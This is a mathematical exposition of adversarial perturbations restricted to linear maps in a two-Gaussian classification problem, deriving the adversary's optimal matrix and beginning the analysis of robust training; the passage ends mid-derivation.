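# Adversaries restricted to linear transforms of the input, and robust training against them

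## Adversarial perturbations, the Gaussian model and a budget on the average

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen by an attacker to make the model give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early definition, "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" of examples from a dataset, and observed that neural networks and some other models misclassify the perturbed examples with high confidence. In the usual illustration, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with this example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such attacks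 as evasion, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model but does not interfere with its training.

An attacker usually picks a new perturbation for every input. A more restricted attacker picks a single matrix and applies it to all inputs, so each perturbation is a linear function of the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced such an attacker in an appendix, for a classification problem with two Gaussian clouds of data. That problem has explicit formulas for both the best matrix and the model that best withstands it, which neural networks lack.

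Any such attacker needs a limit, since otherwise they could replace the picture of the panda with one of a bus. The limit is nearly always on a norm of the perturbation, a measure of its size, which serves as a proxy for the requirement that a person notice no difference. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most common rule lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 (the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, with limit 8/255). Another rule caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the $\ell_2$ norm, at 0.5, with colour values on a scale of 0 to 1. The first rule is much looser by this measure, since changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. The Gaussian problem uses Euclidean length throughout.

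Training can take the attacker into account. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on input $x$ with true label $y$. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low even after the worst allowed change to each input. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The appeal is that a low value is a guarantee: if the loss is small at the maximum, no perturbation in $S$ does much harm.

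That maximum is hard to find for a neural network. One has to search for it, typically with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and moves the result back inside the limit whenever it leaves. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of test images and found that the losses it reached were very close together. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the search comes near the true maximum. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them keeps 75.28% accuracy at the 8/255 limit and classifies 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly. Depending on the dataset and the limit, the robust models still score on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on clean images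 than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

### Two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because ordinary data contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can make indicate a different one. In one experiment, they used a fixed rule to assign each CIFAR-10 class a different target class. They perturbed every training image until an ordinary network classified it as the target class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looked wrong. Yet a network trained on this set classified 43.7% of the untouched test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes.

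The Gaussian problem is a simplified version of this that can be solved on paper. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, comes from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(y\mu^*, \Sigma^*)$. The two classes therefore form clouds of the same shape, centred at $\mu^*$ and $-\mu^*$. The true covariance $\Sigma^*$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that describes how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Its eigenvectors give the directions of each cloud's axes, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them.

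Suppose each class has two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01, and the class means are $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$. Each class then forms a flat elliptical cloud, ten times as wide as it is high. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, so its condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is 100. Moving a point 0.1 to the right hardly makes it unusual for its class, but moving it 0.1 upwards shifts it by a full standard deviation. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this difference by measuring deviations in units of standard deviation. For a deviation $v$ from the mean, it is $\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$. Points at equal Mahalanobis distance from the mean lie on an ellipse with the shape of the cloud, whereas points at equal Euclidean distance lie on a circle.

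The learner does not know $\mu^*$ and $\Sigma^*$ and fits its own $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the latter being the model covariance, by minimising the expected negative log-likelihood

$$\ell(x; y\mu, \Sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - y\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - y\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the input and the mean that the model assigns to its class. The second term grows with $\Sigma$, which stops the learner from shrinking the first term toward zero by choosing an enormous variance. Without an adversary, the true parameters $(\mu^*, \Sigma^*)$ minimize the expected loss, so they define the standard model, the one that ordinary maximum likelihood produces. In one dimension, for example, with the correct mean and a true variance of $s^*$, the expected loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s^*/s + \log s)$ plus a constant, and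 its derivative is zero at $s = s^*$. The expectation is over the true distribution, as if the learner had unlimited data, so none of the vulnerability in this problem comes from too small a sample.

To classify a new input, the learner asks under which of its two Gaussians the input is more likely. The quadratic terms in $x$ cancel and leave

$$\ell(x; -\mu, \Sigma) - \ell(x; \mu, \Sigma) = 2\,x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu ,$$

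so the prediction is $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu)$, a linear rule. (Ilyas and colleagues print it as the label that maximises $\ell$. Since $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, it should be the label that minimises it; the sign rule they arrive at is right.) When $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the true ones, no classifier makes fewer mistakes on clean data. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the same weights, $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, as the well-known optimum for this distribution, with an extra constant that is zero when the classes are equally likely.

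In the two-feature example the weights are $(1, 10)$; the second feature gets ten times the weight of the first because it varies so little. Either feature alone classifies 84% of inputs correctly, and the two together 92%. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.2 in the second feature, towards the wrong class, accuracy falls to 50%, whereas the same shift in the first feature only lowers it to 90%. So only the second feature is non-robust at this size of perturbation, and the two features differ only in scale. The class mean is at a Euclidean distance of 1.005 from the origin, which is halfway to the other class, but only 0.199 from the decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial vulnerability as a mismatch between the Mahalanobis distance that the data induce and the Euclidean distance that limits the attacker.

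Multiplying each input by its label simplifies the later analysis because it reduces fitting two mirrored Gaussians to fitting one. Inputs of class $+1$ are unchanged and follow $\mathcal{N}(\mu^*, \Sigma^*)$. Inputs of class $-1$ follow $\mathcal{N}(-\mu^*, \Sigma^*)$, so changing their sign makes them follow $\mathcal{N}(\mu^*, \Sigma^*)$ too. The loss also stays the same. Since $y^2 = 1$, we have $x - y\mu = y(yx - \mu)$, and the factor $y$ appears twice in the quadratic term and cancels, so $\ell(x; y\mu, \Sigma) = \ell(yx; \mu, \Sigma)$.

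Ilyas and colleagues mention this reduction in one sentence, as a coupling argument. It also holds with the adversary present. A perturbation $\delta$ of $x$ becomes $y\delta$, which has the same length. A matrix $M$ that acts on the deviation gives $M(x - y\mu) = yM(yx - \mu)$, so $M$ acts the same way in both classes. From here on, $x$ stands for the input after multiplication by its label, and $v = x - \mu$ for its deviation.

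### One perturbation per input, or one matrix for all

The per-input attack leads to the problem

$$\min_{\mu,\Sigma}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon} \ell(x + \delta; \mu, \Sigma)\Big],$$

and the linear-map adversary leads to

$$\min_{\mu,\Sigma}\; \max_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(x + Mv; \mu, \Sigma)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|Mv\|_2^2\big] = \varepsilon^2 .$$

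In the first problem, the maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary sees each input before choosing $\delta$ for it and has a separate budget of $\varepsilon$ for each one. In the second, the adversary chooses $M$ once, knowing the distribution and the model but not which inputs will be drawn. Different inputs still move by different amounts, because $M$ multiplies $v$. Both problems fix the budget with an equals sign, but replacing it with "at most" would not change the maximum, because the loss is a convex quadratic in the perturbation and reaches its maximum at the boundary of what the budget allows.

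Ilyas and colleagues work in coordinates along the axes of the data cloud, where $\Sigma^*$ is diagonal. This loses no generality, because rotation preserves Euclidean lengths. They also require $\Sigma$ and $M$ to be diagonal in these coordinates, which does restrict both players. The adversary can stretch or shrink the deviation along each axis but cannot mix axes.

If $M$ has diagonal entries $m_i$, the true variances are $s_i^*$ and the model has the right mean, the mean squared displacement is $\sum_i m_i^2 s_i^*$, which the budget limits to $\varepsilon^2$. The same budget raises the model's mean squared Mahalanobis distance more when the adversary stretches a low-variance direction. Take the two-feature example with the standard model and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so that $\varepsilon^2 = 0.04$. For clean data the distance is 2, with 1 from each feature. Using the whole budget on the second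 feature allows $m_2 = 2$, because $2^2 \times 0.01 = 0.04$. Every deviation in that feature then triples, and the distance rises to $1 + 9 = 10$. Using the whole budget on the first feature allows only $m_1 = 0.2$, and the distance rises to $1.44 + 1 = 2.44$.

An average budget does not limit how far any single input can move. With $m_2 = 2$, an input at the mean of its class does not move, while about 32% of inputs move farther than 0.2, which the per-input attack does not allow. Ilyas and colleagues argue that in high dimension the length of a Gaussian vector stays close to its typical value, so a limit on the average becomes a limit on nearly every input, and they claim that the two problems coincide as $d$ goes to infinity. This holds only if the perturbation spreads over many directions, which the budget does not require.

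One reason to replace the per-input norm limit with a limit on the average is that the per-input optimum is already linear in $v$, or nearly so. At the best $\delta$, the gradient of the loss must point along $\delta$, which gives the condition $\Sigma^{-1}(v + \delta) = \lambda\delta$, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the norm limit. Solving for $\delta$ yields a matrix times $v$. This matrix depends on $\lambda$, which in the per-input problem must be adjusted for each input so that $\delta$ has length exactly $\varepsilon$, so the matrix differs slightly from input to input. Ilyas and colleagues keep the linear form but use one multiplier, and therefore one matrix, for all inputs.

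They also object that the per-input problem is not really a minimax problem, because the expectation stands between the minimum and the maximum. Their proof relies on Danskin's theorem, a result about differentiating a maximum, which they state for an adversary that chooses a point in a compact, finite-dimensional set. A diagonal $M$ fits that description because it is just $d$ numbers. The objection is more about convenience than principle, because one can move the maximum outside the expectation by letting the adversary choose a whole function from inputs to perturbations. The per-input problem is then a minimax problem with an infinite-dimensional adversary. Restricting that function to linear maps makes the adversary finite-dimensional, so ordinary calculus is enough.

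Both adversaries know the model's parameters, so in NIST's vocabulary they are white-box attackers, which are studied to test a system against the worst case. They also know the true label $y$. They need it because a linear map acts on the deviation from the mean of the correct class, and $y$ identifies that class. This is normal for worst-case training, and the loss of Mądry and colleagues also contains the true label.

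The adversary's objective is less usual. NIST notes that most predictive models learn only a decision boundary, but the learner here fits a density to each class and derives its boundary from those densities. The adversary raises the negative log-likelihood of each input under the correct class, whether or not the predicted label changes. It can do this even by moving an input that is already on the safe side of its class mean farther from the boundary. Other work on Gaussian classes counts mistakes instead, with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) covers Gaussians with the same variance in every direction, and *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* covers Gaussians of any shape.

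## Deriving the adversary's best linear map

The adversary can raise only one term of the loss. The log-determinant and the constant in the negative log-likelihood do not depend on the input, so an attack has to raise half the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$\tfrac12\,(v+\delta)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta),$$

where $v$ is the input's deviation and $\delta$ the perturbation. This is a quadratic function of $\delta$, and so is the squared length that the budget limits. The derivative of a quadratic is linear, so finding the best attack only requires solving linear equations.

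In the earlier example, the variances of the two features differ by a factor of 100, which leaves the adversary hardly any choice. From here on, the running example is a less extreme one, with two uncorrelated features whose standard deviations are 16 and 5, so the variances are 256 and 25. The budget is $\varepsilon^2 = 20$, or $\varepsilon \approx 4.47$. The adversary attacks the standard model, which has the true covariance.

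### The best perturbation of a single input

Start with the per-input attack. For a fixed $v$, the adversary looks for the $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$ that makes the quadratic above as large as possible. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a price:

$$F(\delta) = \tfrac12\,(v+\delta)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta) \;-\; \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|\delta\|_2^2 - \varepsilon^2\right).$$

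The adversary gains the first term and pays $\lambda/2$ for each unit of squared length. At the best $\delta$ the gradient of $F$ is zero, which gives

$$\Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta) = \lambda\delta .$$

Collecting the terms in $\delta$ on one side gives $(\lambda I - \Sigma^{-1})\,\delta = \Sigma^{-1}v$. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma$ gives $(\lambda\Sigma - I)\,\delta = v$, and therefore

$$\delta = (\lambda\Sigma - I)^{-1}v .$$

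This is Lemma 1 of Ilyas and colleagues. (They leave out the factor ½ on the length limit when they differentiate it, which would put $2\lambda$ where they have $\lambda$. The slip is harmless, because the budget determines the value of the multiplier either way.)

Along an axis where the model's variance is $s_i$, the formula becomes $\delta_i = v_i/(\lambda s_i - 1)$, where $\lambda$ must satisfy $\sum_i \delta_i^2 = \varepsilon^2$. For example, an input one standard deviation above the mean in both features has $v = (16, 5)$, which gives $\lambda = 0.0854$ and $\delta = (0.77, 4.41)$. The input deviates about three times as far in the first feature as in the second, yet nearly all of the perturbation goes into the second.

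Gradient ascent arrives at the same perturbation. It starts with $\delta = 0$, and each round computes the gradient $\Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta)$, rescales it to length $\varepsilon$, and uses the result as the new $\delta$. The first round gives $(1.33, 4.27)$, the second $(0.80, 4.40)$ and the third $(0.77, 4.41)$, after which little changes. Computing the gradient multiplies the first component of $v+\delta$ by 1/256 and the second by 1/25, so the second soon dominates. The method converges when the gradient points in the same direction as $\delta$, which is the condition $\Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta) = \lambda\delta$.

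Something similar happens in neural networks. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) approximates a network near an input by a linear function whose matrix is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The usual iterated attack then behaves like the power method, which multiplies a vector by a matrix repeatedly until the vector lines up with the direction that the matrix stretches most. In the paper's experiments, the perturbations did line up with these directions, the dominant singular vectors of the Jacobian. The corresponding matrix in the Gaussian problem is $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which expresses deviations in units of standard deviation and so stretches the axis of least variance the most.

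Lemma 1 has an exception. If $v = (16, 0)$, the input has no deviation in the second feature, and the formula puts the whole perturbation into the first feature ($\delta_2 = 0$). The adversary's best choices are instead $(1.73, 4.12)$ and $(1.73, -4.12)$. Here $\lambda$ is exactly $1/25$, and $\lambda\Sigma - I$ has no inverse. Gaussian data produce such an input with probability zero, so Lemma 1 covers almost every input. Still, an input very near its class mean in the second feature can move more than 4 units in that feature. A single matrix cannot produce such moves for all inputs, because it moves small deviations by small amounts.

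### One matrix for every input

The linear-map adversary has to choose $M$ before seeing the inputs, so only averages matter. Let $S = \mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of the deviations, which equals the true covariance $\Sigma^*$ when the model has the right mean. With a price on the average budget, the adversary maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\,(v+Mv)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v+Mv)\right] - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}\|Mv\|_2^2 - \varepsilon^2\right).$$

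Setting the derivative with respect to every entry of $M$ to zero gives

$$\Sigma^{-1}(I+M)\,S = \lambda M S .$$

If the data vary in every direction, $S$ has an inverse and cancels from both sides, which leaves $\Sigma^{-1}(I+M) = \lambda M$. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ on the left gives $I + M = \lambda\Sigma M$, or $(\lambda\Sigma - I)M = I$, so

$$M = (\lambda\Sigma - I)^{-1} .$$

This is Lemma 2, and the matrix has the same form as in Lemma 1. The data affect $M$ only through the single value of $\lambda$. The rest of $M$ depends on the model's covariance $\Sigma$, so a learner can weaken the attack by changing $\Sigma$ without changing the data.

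In the coordinates of the cloud's axes, the diagonal entries of $M$ and the budget are

$$m_i = \frac{1}{\lambda s_i - 1}, \qquad \sum_i \frac{s_i^*}{(\lambda s_i - 1)^2} = \varepsilon^2 ,$$

where $s_i^*$ is the true variance along axis $i$. The sum falls steadily from infinity to zero as $\lambda$ rises from $1/\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$, with $\sigma_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue. Trial and error therefore finds $\lambda$ quickly. In the running example, $\lambda = 0.08$ corresponds to a mean squared displacement of 25.7 and $\lambda = 0.1$ to one of 11.5. The budget of 20 requires $\lambda \approx 0.0854$.

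The scalings are then $m_1 \approx 0.048$ and $m_2 \approx 0.881$. Every deviation grows by about 5% in the first feature and 88% in the second, so the attacked cloud has standard deviations of 16.8 and 9.4 instead of 16 and 5. The mean loss rises by

$$\tfrac12\left[(1.048^2 - 1) + (1.881^2 - 1)\right] \approx 1.32 .$$

The adversary uses 19.4 of its 20 units of budget on the second feature. A small increase in the budget raises the loss by about $\lambda/2$ per unit, which is 0.043 here. Raising the budget from 20 to 21 actually increases the loss by 0.042.

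To see why the adversary spends most where the model's variance is small, let $r$ be the root-mean-square displacement along one axis. Against the standard model, a stretch with displacement $r$ along an axis of variance $s$ raises the mean loss by

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{r^2}{2s} .$$

Both terms are larger when $s$ is small. In the running example, a displacement of 1 in the second feature raises the loss by 0.22, while the same displacement in the first raises it by only 0.064.

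The first term appears because the displacement points the same way as the deviation, so inputs already far from the mean move farther out. A uniform shift or random noise moves some inputs outwards and others inwards, so the first term averages to zero and only the second remains. The following figures are for six perturbations with the same average budget of 20.

| Perturbation | Rise in mean loss |
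|---|---|
| Best linear map, $m = (0.048, 0.881)$ | 1.32 |
| Stretch of the second feature only, $m = (0, 0.894)$ | 1.29 |
| Equal stretch of both features, $m = (0.267, 0.267)$ | 0.60 |
| One fixed shift for all inputs, in the second feature | 0.40 |
| Stretch of the first feature only, $m = (0.280, 0)$ | 0.32 |
| Random noise, equally strong in both features | 0.22 |

The best map still uses a little of the budget on the first feature. For a small displacement $r$ along any axis, the gain is proportional to $r$ but the budget used is $r^2$, so the first bit of displacement uses very little budget relative to its gain. When the total budget is very small, the amount used on each axis is inversely proportional to that axis's variance, and the first feature gets 8.9% of the total. At a budget of 20, it gets 2.9%. However large the budget, the first feature never gets more than 3.0 units, because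 $\lambda$ always stays above $1/25$.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse an adversary that faces a fixed price $C$ in place of a fixed budget. Their Theorem 1 gives the damage to the standard model as

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\Sigma^* - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d ,$$

which is the sum of $(1+m_i)^2 - 1$ over the axes. Two details need repair. The adversary in the theorem pays $C\|\delta\|_2$, but the linear perturbation in the proof is only optimal if it pays $\frac{C}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$. And the trace gives the rise in the mean squared Mahalanobis distance, which is twice the rise in the loss.

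The theorem also implies that loss rises least for a round cloud, among clouds with the same total variance. At $C = 0.0854$, the loss rises by 1.32 for the running example and by 0.19 for a round cloud with the same total variance of 281. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because at that value of $C$ the adversary uses only 2.3 units on the round cloud instead of 20.

With a budget of 20 for both, the loss of the round cloud rises by 0.60. It is still the least vulnerable shape because stretching all deviations by the same factor is the best the adversary can do against it, while a better map exists for any other shape. The adversary can use this uniform stretch on any shape, and the resulting rise depends only on the budget, the total variance and the number of features.

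### Which solution is the maximum

Setting a derivative to zero finds minima and other stationary points as well as maxima. The budget equation for $\lambda$ can have several solutions, and $(\lambda\Sigma - I)^{-1}$ is a different matrix for each. The earlier example, with variances 1 and 0.01 and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.04$, has four:

| $\lambda$ | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Mean squared Mahalanobis distance |
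|---|---|---|---|
| 150.0 | 0.007 | 2.00 | 10.01 |
| 49.7 | 0.021 | −1.99 | 2.02 |
| 6.93 | 0.169 | −1.07 | 1.37 |
| −4.69 | −0.176 | −0.955 | 0.68 |

On clean data the distance is 2, so two of the four maps help the model. Among diagonal maps, the solution with $\lambda = 49.7$ is a local maximum. It multiplies each deviation in the second feature by about −1, reflecting inputs across the mean. This uses the whole budget but leaves them about as far from the mean as before. An adversary that improves a diagonal map in small steps could get stuck there. With a full matrix it can escape, because shifting the second feature slightly in proportion to the first raises the distance within the same budget.

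A short argument rules out the last three. Suppose that some $m_i$ is negative. Changing its sign leaves $m_i^2$, and therefore the budget, unchanged, but replaces $(1 - |m_i|)^2$ by $(1 + |m_i|)^2$ in the loss, which is larger. So at the true maximum no $m_i$ is negative. Since $m_i = 1/(\lambda s_i - 1)$ is never zero either, every $\lambda s_i - 1$ must be positive, and so

$$\lambda > \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)} .$$

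The argument does not depend on the size of $\varepsilon$. The adversary uses steadily less of its budget as $\lambda$ increases above this bound, so exactly one value of $\lambda$ matches any given budget.

The per-input problem has a similar condition. Let $\delta$ satisfy $\Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta) = \lambda\delta$, and let $\delta'$ be any other perturbation of the same length. Since $F$ is quadratic and its gradient vanishes at $\delta$,

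$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x+\delta') = \tfrac12\,(\delta'-\delta)^\top(\lambda I - \Sigma^{-1})(\delta'-\delta) .$$

If $\lambda$ is at least $1/\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so no perturbation of the same length beats $\delta$. If $\lambda$ is smaller, some $\delta'$ makes the right-hand side negative and so is a better attack. This is a standard result on optimising a quadratic function over a ball or sphere. *Sequential subspace methods on Stiefel manifold optimization* (2024) gives the minimisation version, in which the multiplier cannot exceed the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, and attributes it to a 1982 paper by Sorensen.

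Ilyas and colleagues exclude the unwanted solutions in a different way, which works only for small budgets. They set aside negative values of $\lambda$, for which the map shrinks every deviation and so helps the model. Their Lemma 5 then considers a positive $\lambda$ with $\lambda s_k < 1$ for some axis $k$. Then $(\lambda s_k - 1)^2$ is less than 1, so the map spends more than $s_k^*$ on that axis alone, and $s_k^*$ is at least $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma^*)$. A budget below $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma^*)$ therefore rules out such a $\lambda$. (The proof writes $\varepsilon$ where it means $\varepsilon^2$, and its last line squares $\sigma_{\min}$ although the inequality above it does not.)

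That reasoning is sound but unnecessary. It shows that no unwanted solution has a positive $\lambda$ when the budget is small. The sign-change argument shows that the unwanted solutions are never the maximum, whatever the budget, so it does not matter whether they exist. The difference is important when a cloud is very thin in some direction. Lemma 5 covers the running example, since 20 is less than 25. It does not apply to the earlier example, where the budget of 0.04 is four times the smallest variance, yet the best map there is still the one with $\lambda$ above 100. With nearly redundant features, the smallest variance is close to zero, so Lemma 5 would cover almost no budgets.

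### No other function does better

For this loss, an adversary limited to linear maps can do as well as one that can use any function from inputs to perturbations with the same average budget. Saving the budget for particular inputs or choosing perturbations at random does not help.

Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier of the best map $M$. Consider one input and the quantity

$$\tfrac12\,(v+\delta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v+\delta) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

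as a function of $\delta$. Its matrix of second derivatives is $\Sigma^{-1} - \lambda I$. Because $\lambda$ exceeds $1/\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$, this matrix is negative definite, which means that the function curves downwards in every direction and has a single peak. The peak is where the gradient is zero, at $\delta = Mv$. So for this input no perturbation at all gives a higher value than $Mv$.

The same is true for every input, so it is also true on average. If $\delta(x)$ is any perturbation function,

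$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\delta(x))\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+Mv)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}\|\delta(x)\|_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\|Mv\|_2^2\right).$$

The map $M$ uses the whole budget, so no function within the budget can make the last bracket positive. The mean loss under $\delta(x)$ is therefore at most the mean loss under $M$.

The derivation does not require Gaussian data. The data may be skewed or fall into several clumps, as long as their second moments are finite. For $\lambda$ to exist, the data must also vary along the model's axis of least variance. If they do not, $M$ may be unable to use the whole budget. The adversary then does best by using the rest along that axis, for instance by giving all inputs the same shift.

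If every perturbation in a per-input attack has length $\varepsilon$, the mean squared length is $\varepsilon^2$. The attack then fits the linear-map adversary's average budget for the same $\varepsilon$, and therefore cannot raise the mean loss by more than $M$ does. The linear-map adversary has an advantage because it can move some inputs farther than $\varepsilon$.

Al Taha, Yan and Bitar (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Regret Optimal Control using the Wasserstein Distance*, found the same map in control theory. They design controllers for a system subject to random disturbances. An adversary chooses the distribution of the disturbances within a limited Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. The objective is quadratic with matrix $C$. Multiplying each disturbance by $\gamma(\gamma I - C)^{-1}$, where $\gamma$ is a multiplier, gives the worst distribution. When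 $C = \Sigma^{-1}$ and $\gamma = \lambda$, this matrix equals $I + M$.

For any positive limit on the distance, they find exactly one suitable $\gamma$ above the largest eigenvalue of $C$. This agrees with the bound on $\lambda$ above, and again the budget need not be small. Their theorem requires the reference distribution to have a density but not to be Gaussian. An earlier version in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) required an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian.

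Under quadratic loss, an adversary restricted to linear maps does as well as an unrestricted one. Under another loss, the best perturbation need not be proportional to the deviation, and a linear adversary can do much worse. For example, suppose the adversary wants to cause wrong labels. The data have one feature, whose product with the label has mean 1 and variance 1, and the classifier uses only the feature's sign. It is right 84% of the time. With an average budget of 0.1, the best linear map increases all deviations by 32% and reduces accuracy to 78%. An adversary free to use any function would push the 31% of inputs for which this product lies between 0 and 0.93 just past zero and leave the rest unchanged, reducing accuracy to 53%.

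### When the matrix must be diagonal

In the coordinates of the cloud's axes, the best matrix is diagonal even though we didn't require it to be. In other coordinates, it generally is not diagonal. Suppose that the features, such as the columns of a table or the pixels of an image, are correlated, and that an adversary may only rescale each feature's deviation by its own factor. Then $M$ must be diagonal in the feature coordinates, although neither $S$ nor $\Sigma$ is.

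With $m$ for the list of diagonal entries, the mean of the quadratic term is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}(1+m_i)(1+m_j)\,(\Sigma^{-1})_{ij}\,S_{ij} .$$

The products $(\Sigma^{-1})_{ij}S_{ij}$ form the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}\circ S$, where $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The budget is $\sum_i m_i^2 S_{ii} = \varepsilon^2$. Setting the derivatives with respect to the $m_i$ to zero gives $(\Sigma^{-1}\circ S)(\mathbf{1}+m) = \lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(S)\,m$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $\mathrm{diag}(S)$ is $S$ with all off-diagonal entries set to zero. Collecting the terms in $m$ gives

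$$\left(\lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(S) - \Sigma^{-1}\circ S\right)m = c .$$

The entries of $c$ are the row sums of $\Sigma^{-1}\circ S$, which are also the diagonal entries of $S\Sigma^{-1}$. Against the standard model they all equal 1. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, $\Sigma^{-1}\circ S$ is diagonal too, and the solution is again $m_i = 1/(\lambda s_i - 1)$. Otherwise the factors depend on one another, and this system of equations replaces Lemma 2.

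For the standard model with two features of variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the equations give both features the same factor, $m_1 = m_2 = 1/(\lambda - 1)$, because the features are interchangeable. A budget of $\varepsilon^2 = 0.02$ sets this factor to 0.1, so $\lambda = 11$. All deviations grow by 10%, and the mean loss rises from 1 to 1.21, excluding the terms that do not depend on the input.

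A full matrix can do much more with the same budget. The axes of this cloud are the diagonals of the plane. Along one of them the two features rise and fall together, with variance 1.9. Along the other they move in opposite directions, with variance 0.1. Lemma 2 gives $\lambda \approx 32.7$, a stretch of 1.6% along the first axis and 44% along the second. In the original coordinates the matrix is

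$$M \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.229 & -0.213 \\ -0.213 & 0.229 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the loss rises by about 0.56, more than two and a half times as much as with the diagonal map. The negative entries make the difference. When both features are one unit above their means, which is typical for these data, each moves by only 0.016. When one is a unit above and the other a unit below, which is rare, each moves 0.44 farther from its mean. The full map spends almost all of its budget on making unusual disagreements between the features larger. A diagonal map cannot do this, because the movement of one feature cannot depend on the other.

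For a maximum, the matrix $\lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(S) - \Sigma^{-1}\circ S$ must now have no negative eigenvalue, which in this example means $\lambda \ge 9.53$. The solution with equal factors meets this condition only for budgets up to 0.0275.

At $\varepsilon^2 = 0.08$, the equal factors are 0.2 and raise the loss by 0.44, but the adversary can raise it by 0.50 with factors of 0.279 and −0.045, assigned to the features in either order. *On local minimizers of generalized trust-region subproblem* (2021) studies this wider class of problems, with a quadratic objective and a weighted quadratic limit. There too, a non-global local optimum has a multiplier that violates the eigenvalue condition.

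These complications don't arise in the appendix by Ilyas and colleagues, because its basis follows the principal axes of the data, which the learner can find by ordinary maximum likelihood. The model covariance is also diagonal in this basis, and so is the full matrix $(\lambda\Sigma - I)^{-1}$, so requiring $M$ to be diagonal doesn't weaken the adversary. Their proof of Lemma 2 differentiates as if $M$ were a full matrix, which gives the right answer in this basis. It would give the wrong answer for an adversary that can only rescale individual pixels, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated.

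## Training against the best map

In the minimax problem, the learner first chooses a mean and a covariance, and the adversary then chooses the matrix that most increases this model's loss. The learner tries to minimize the loss after that response. The adversary's matrix, $M = (\lambda\Sigma - I)^{-1}$, depends on the model covariance $\Sigma$, so assuming more variance along an axis where the data vary little reduces the adversary's perturbation along that axis but worsens the fit to clean data.

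Ilyas and colleagues fit the model to a fixed map, then use Danskin's theorem to argue that the resulting equations still hold when the adversary can change the map in response to the model. Their solution is correct, but the theorem does not quite cover their case.

### Fitting the model to a fixed map

Suppose the adversary commits to one matrix $M$ and never changes it. In the coordinates of the cloud's axes, let $a_i$ be the true variance along axis $i$ (written $s_i^*$ above), $s_i$ the model's variance and $m_i$ the adversary's scaling. Apart from a constant, the mean loss is the sum over the axes of

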